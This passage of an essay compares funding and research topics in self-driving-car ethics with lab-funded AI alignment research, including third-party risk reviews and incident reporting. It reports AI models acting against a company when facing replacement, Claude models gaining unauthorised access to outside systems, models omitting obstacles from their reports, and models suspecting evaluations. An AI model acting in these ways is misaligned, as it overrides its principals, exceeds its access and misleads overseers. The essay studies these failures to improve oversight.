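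Crash dilemmas do not dominate all moral testing of language models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios, of which 15 are trolley problems, including one about a self-driving car. Researchers who study everyday conflicts or moral competence have often started by criticising the older tests.

Free data and engineers' wish for a repeatable test are enough to explain why crash dilemmas survived as tests. Carmakers' money does not explain it. A Japanese public grant paid for Takemoto's 2026 study, and Jin and colleagues thank the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the German research ministry, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute.

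The companies involved have mostly supported the alternatives. Several researchers at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, helped to write MoReBench, and Google DeepMind staff helped to write the *Nature* proposal. Both companies have an interest in how people test AI. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of moral competence would help to justify deploying AI systems and to win public trust, both of which would benefit a developer whose models passed.

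## What the car case implies for alignment research funded by AI labs

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims and keep to the limits that their developers and users intend. The companies that build these systems, often called labs, pay for much of it. A sceptic could repeat both charges from the debate about self-driving cars: that researchers concentrate on a few dramatic cases and neglect routine conduct, and that they do so because of company money. As in that debate, each charge needs its own evidence.

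### Who pays

A lab supports its own alignment team with salaries and computing power, which do not appear in lists of grants. For money from outside the labs, a useful summary is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform updated on 1 November. The figures for its thirteen main funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The totals also include training courses and policy work, and Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Six of the thirteen show where the money comes from:

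| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors, none of them major AI companies or their employees |
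| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Labs and their suppliers also support outside researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody has published how much each backer gave. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells AI training data, offers $5 million in grants but excludes startups that sell such data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023. It has named no new grantees in 2026 and seems to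 be winding the fund down.

Governments have also become major funders. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong of the field's funding and publications, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. In the United States, universities can apply to AI Forge, a programme run by two federal research agencies, for awards of about $1.5 million to study how to interpret and control AI systems.

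Charitable and industry money overlap more in alignment research than they did in research on cars, where Reid Hoffman was the clearest example of someone providing both. In 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. That centre is now called Macroscopic and plans to give away up to $100 million this year. A comparison of company and charitable money has to allow for this overlap, although owning shares in a lab does not prove that a donor favours it.

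Coefficient Giving has tried to limit such conflicts. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, by default donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. They want their AI policy funding to be independent of any financial interest in the companies it could affect.

### What labs and universities publish

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of academic research with that of tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such funding can improve a company's public image, influence events and decisions at universities, shape the questions individual scientists ask, and help the company find receptive academics. A company can find receptive academics without changing anyone's mind. This resembles the more cautious claim about car-industry funding,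 that carmakers' invitations made certain philosophers better known. Similar strategies in two industries are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show how much the money changed what researchers studied.

Influence can be more direct inside a lab, because an employer can assign topics to its staff. One way to test for this is to compare the topics that labs and universities publish on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The study divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI got half the credit for a paper if two of the four authors worked there.

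A language model identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses of released systems, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive".

They found that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with the high-risk areas. But the figure for universities was just 6%, which makes it hard to blame the neglect on lab money alone. Dividing the number of papers on each topic by each group's total (1,527 for companies and 3,578 for universities) shows where the two differ:

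| Topic | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to accuracy, a routine problem that can lose them customers. Universities devoted larger shares to medicine, misinformation and finance. The shares were about equal for flattery, persuasion and addiction, where a company might be expected to avoid awkward findings. These comparisons are rough because there were so few papers on each topic.

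Lab money could still contribute to neglect by both groups. Academics cannot study conversations without access to them, and the study counted academics with lab grants as academics. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises improbable but catastrophic risks from the model itself. They trace this philosophy through both companies and universities. Philosophers' familiarity with the trolley problem played a similar role in the debate about cars.

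The study's headline figure measures attention to routine conduct less directly than it appears to. A lab that tests whether a model flatters users is studying routine conduct, even if it does so before release. The search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors. The study also could not count work that labs did not publish, and Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons. The study's sponsors included the Omidyar Network, which had also contributed to the fund that supported the Moral Machine.

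### Tests with few ways out

Some alignment tests look much like crash dilemmas. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed models from several developers in fictional companies and let them read and send email. The models learned that the company planned to replace them, or that its plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions. Models from every developer acted against the company at least sometimes.

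Anthropic published the main objection itself. Its researchers had deliberately limited the options and pushed the models towards a choice between failing and causing harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. They had also put the important facts close together, which may have made the harmful option unusually obvious. At the time, they knew of no such behaviour in actual use.

The Moral Machine also had fixed options and perfect information, but in a crash dilemma somebody dies whatever the car does. In Anthropic's test, the models could avoid harming anyone by accepting failure. The test therefore has a right answer, so LaCroix's objection to using dilemmas as benchmarks does not apply to it. Anthropic also recorded what the models did with their tools, which is closer to conduct than a preference between two pictures.

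*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), criticises the wider research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers do not want. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. Those researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory. Summerfield and colleagues want research on scheming to continue, but with more rigour.

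One way to address their criticism is to compare how often a model does harm with and without a motive. Anthropic's researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's. That makes their study more than an anecdote, but it cannot show how often such situations arise in practice.

Defenders of these tests can reply that the rarest failures may be the gravest, and that ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. If a model completes n independent trials without failing, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

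3/n.

A model that completes 10,000 trials without failing could still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000, which would be 300,000 failures a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take about three billion successful trials. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had the same difficulty with test driving. Researchers therefore create situations in which failure is more likely, just as engineers crash cars into barriers instead of waiting for accidents. Such tests can show how a model fails, but they don't measure how often it will fail in ordinary use.

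In 2025, this defence relied largely on failures that had not yet happened outside tests, but real failures had occurred by late 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

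These incidents make it harder to dismiss serious failures as something researchers imagined. But they also involved a wrong network setting and a false instruction, which are more like Uber's delayed braking than a choice between two harms. Researchers who study only carefully staged scenarios are unlikely to discover that someone has set up the test itself incorrectly.

### Models that suspect a test

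People who used the Moral Machine knew that nobody would die. AI models may also suspect that a situation is artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither the thought nor the belief proves that the model behaved differently because of it. But if a model suspects a test almost every time, the results are weak evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

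Staged tests of everyday work have the same weakness. Records of actual use largely avoid it because users ask questions they want answered.

### What labs have found about everyday work

Anthropic used such records for *Values in the Wild* (2025). Its researchers took 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with Claude during one week, kept about 308,000 in which the answers involved more than plain facts, and had a language model identify the values Claude expressed, such as professionalism or clarity. Nobody had limited Claude to two answers or decided beforehand what was at stake.

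The sample came only from users of Anthropic's own chatbot. Strauss and colleagues make the same criticism of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing individual users. In 2025, Clio did not cover businesses that had built their own products on Claude. Those products may use different instructions and safeguards, so a study of chatbot users cannot establish how Claude behaves in them.

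OpenAI has tested something close to fault reporting, namely whether its models mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. In two tests reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models left out such obstacles more often than the previous model had. A user may then never learn that part of the work was impossible. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI published this finding while launching the models, so its commercial interest did not keep it from studying a routine fault or reporting an unwelcome result.

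The most detailed study in this group concerns AI agents that share a job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases, and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats k of them, the average cost in dollars is

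[4,000k + 500(100 − k)]/100 = 500 + 35k.

The budget allows 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would miss half of the 28 cases. Catching 27, enough to meet the safety goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible to see which one the agents would favour.

One study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught on average about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A lab could not have predicted either result by testing one agent on its own.

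The main explanation in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix harm when they discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues used a regression to account for whether agents had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The single agent's estimated advantage, averaged over the models, fell from 24 percentage points to 4, which was not statistically significant. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

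Group chats and mutual review did not reliably improve the teams' results. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

This is routine conduct in the same sense as a car's everyday driving. The program's threshold for treatment determined how many people would go untreated, much as a car's lane position divides risk between a cyclist and a passenger, though no agent chose between two named patients. The agents could not avoid the trade-off, but they could choose any point along it.

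The Anthropic Fellows Program funded the study, two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and every model was a version of Claude. Lab money therefore paid for research on everyday work, and the results were unflattering to the lab's own products. The lab's influence is easier to see in how the researchers defined good behaviour. In a further task, teams wrote consulting proposals, and a Claude model graded their ethics on eight dimensions from Claude's constitution, the document setting out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This is a reasonable way to test whether the training worked, but a high score could not show that the standard was right, because Anthropic had written the standard and trained both the model under test and the grader.

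### Why the car record is only a partial guide

Carmakers mostly disowned crash dilemmas, and the record of what they funded gives little sign that they steered researchers towards the topic. This is weak reassurance about AI labs, because research on crash dilemmas needed nothing from carmakers, while AI labs own the models and design many of the staged tests. Outsiders can put questions to a released model, but Strauss and colleagues point out that only the company has full access to user logs, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust the model, and internal test results. A lab can influence research by deciding who sees these things, even if it never makes a grant.

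It is harder to tell which research a lab's interests would favor. A report of a scheming model may advertise how clever the model is, as Ganesh thought crash dilemmas did for cars, but it may also alarm customers and give regulators a reason to intervene. Research on everyday faults can improve a product, but it can also supply evidence for a lawsuit. So we can't infer a commercial motive just because a lab studies dramatic failures.

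Access makes a clearer difference. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

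They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, not the systems or records behind it. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have judged this for themselves.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. The right to veto did not stop them from publishing a critical result, but that does not show how an evaluator would behave if the findings were worse or a future contract were at risk.

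The terms have since improved. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, wrote that Anthropic had given six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR used extensive non-public data to assess another part of the August report, on AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk had been low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of better access.

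Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. That power is the most serious of these problems, because more staff or greater openness would not remove it.

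Preparing evidence for METR, an outside organisation, nevertheless helped Anthropic find a gap in its own search for break-ins. The company had first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It discovered the fourth in August, after assembling transcripts for METR and realising that the first search had missed some with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

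### Auditing topics by funder

An audit could compare what researchers study under different sponsors. Sorting papers by employer, as Strauss and colleagues did, is a start, but it would count Srinivasan as a Harvard researcher and overlook the Anthropic fellowship. A fuller audit would record salaries, grants, computing credits and access to unreleased models. It would also record whether each study gave the model a fixed set of options or an open-ended task, and whether the situation was staged or real. If the funding were dated, auditors could check whether researchers changed topics after receiving it and compare them with similar researchers who received none.

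An audit that counted only grants would miss some of the most important sponsors of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability teams, whose salaries may account for much of the difference.

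Auditors would also need to know about work that labs started but did not publish. Labs could register major safety studies in advance, naming the sponsor and the research question, and later state whether they had published the results. A short delay before the register became public could protect commercial plans.

### Independent funds

Independent funding can protect researchers whose findings might offend a lab, and far more of it is available now than ever was for the ethics of self-driving cars. But it may not broaden the research agenda. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants aim to reduce existential risk. Coefficient Giving's call would exclude a proposal to study how chatbots advise tenants facing eviction,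 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably have little interest in it.

These funders have good reasons to care about catastrophes, and they are free to choose their causes. A public or pooled fund could set aside part of its budget for routine conduct, with reviewers who know the settings where people use AI, such as clinics and housing offices. Public bodies already do some of this work. In June 2026, AISI introduced RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. Its questions are worded the way real users ask them, in five languages and in both text and speech.

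### Access to data

Outsiders cannot see how people use a private system just because they have funding. Strauss and colleagues propose a scheme similar to the reporting of financial trades. For high-risk uses, a company would supply event logs with statistical noise added to protect individuals, traces of what the system did, and a record of each model's version, training methods and known limits. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand access. Legal protection would encourage companies to share data and researchers to examine it.

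Noise added to shared logs to hide any one person's conversation also tends to hide a failure that happened only once. The logs would therefore be better for measuring common faults, such as omitted obstacles, than for finding rare disasters. Investigators looking for a single dangerous act would need controlled access to the original transcripts.

Embedded evaluators can provide that access, and labs other than Anthropic have let METR in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

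In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. She thinks this would let labs copy one another's safety methods, let outside scientists join the debate about standards, and make overly friendly evaluators easier to spot. That partly answers Gyges, since readers would have less need to rely on METR's independence. They would still have to trust that METR had not invented or concealed evidence, and some material would stay secret. In one investigation, METR published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

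### Reporting incidents

Strauss and colleagues complain that outside researchers often learn about AI incidents only from the press. They suggest a system like the one for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions but have legal protection when they do so in good faith. NHTSA's reporting rule for self-driving cars is a closer model, since it gave regulators grounds to penalise Cruise for incomplete reports.

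Incidents are harder to define for AI than for cars. A car crash usually leaves visible damage, but a program that misses sepsis cases or a report that doesn't mention that a file was missing may look like finished work. If labs had to report only break-ins and catastrophes, regulators would learn little about routine failures.

A better rule would require labs to report serious harm within days, with the relevant logs, and to publish regular figures for common faults together with the number of tasks checked. Without that number, a regulator could not tell whether 300 unreported obstacles came from a thousand tasks or a million. Outside auditors would also need to check a random sample of tasks themselves, because a model that fails to mention an obstacle to its user may also leave it out of the lab's records.
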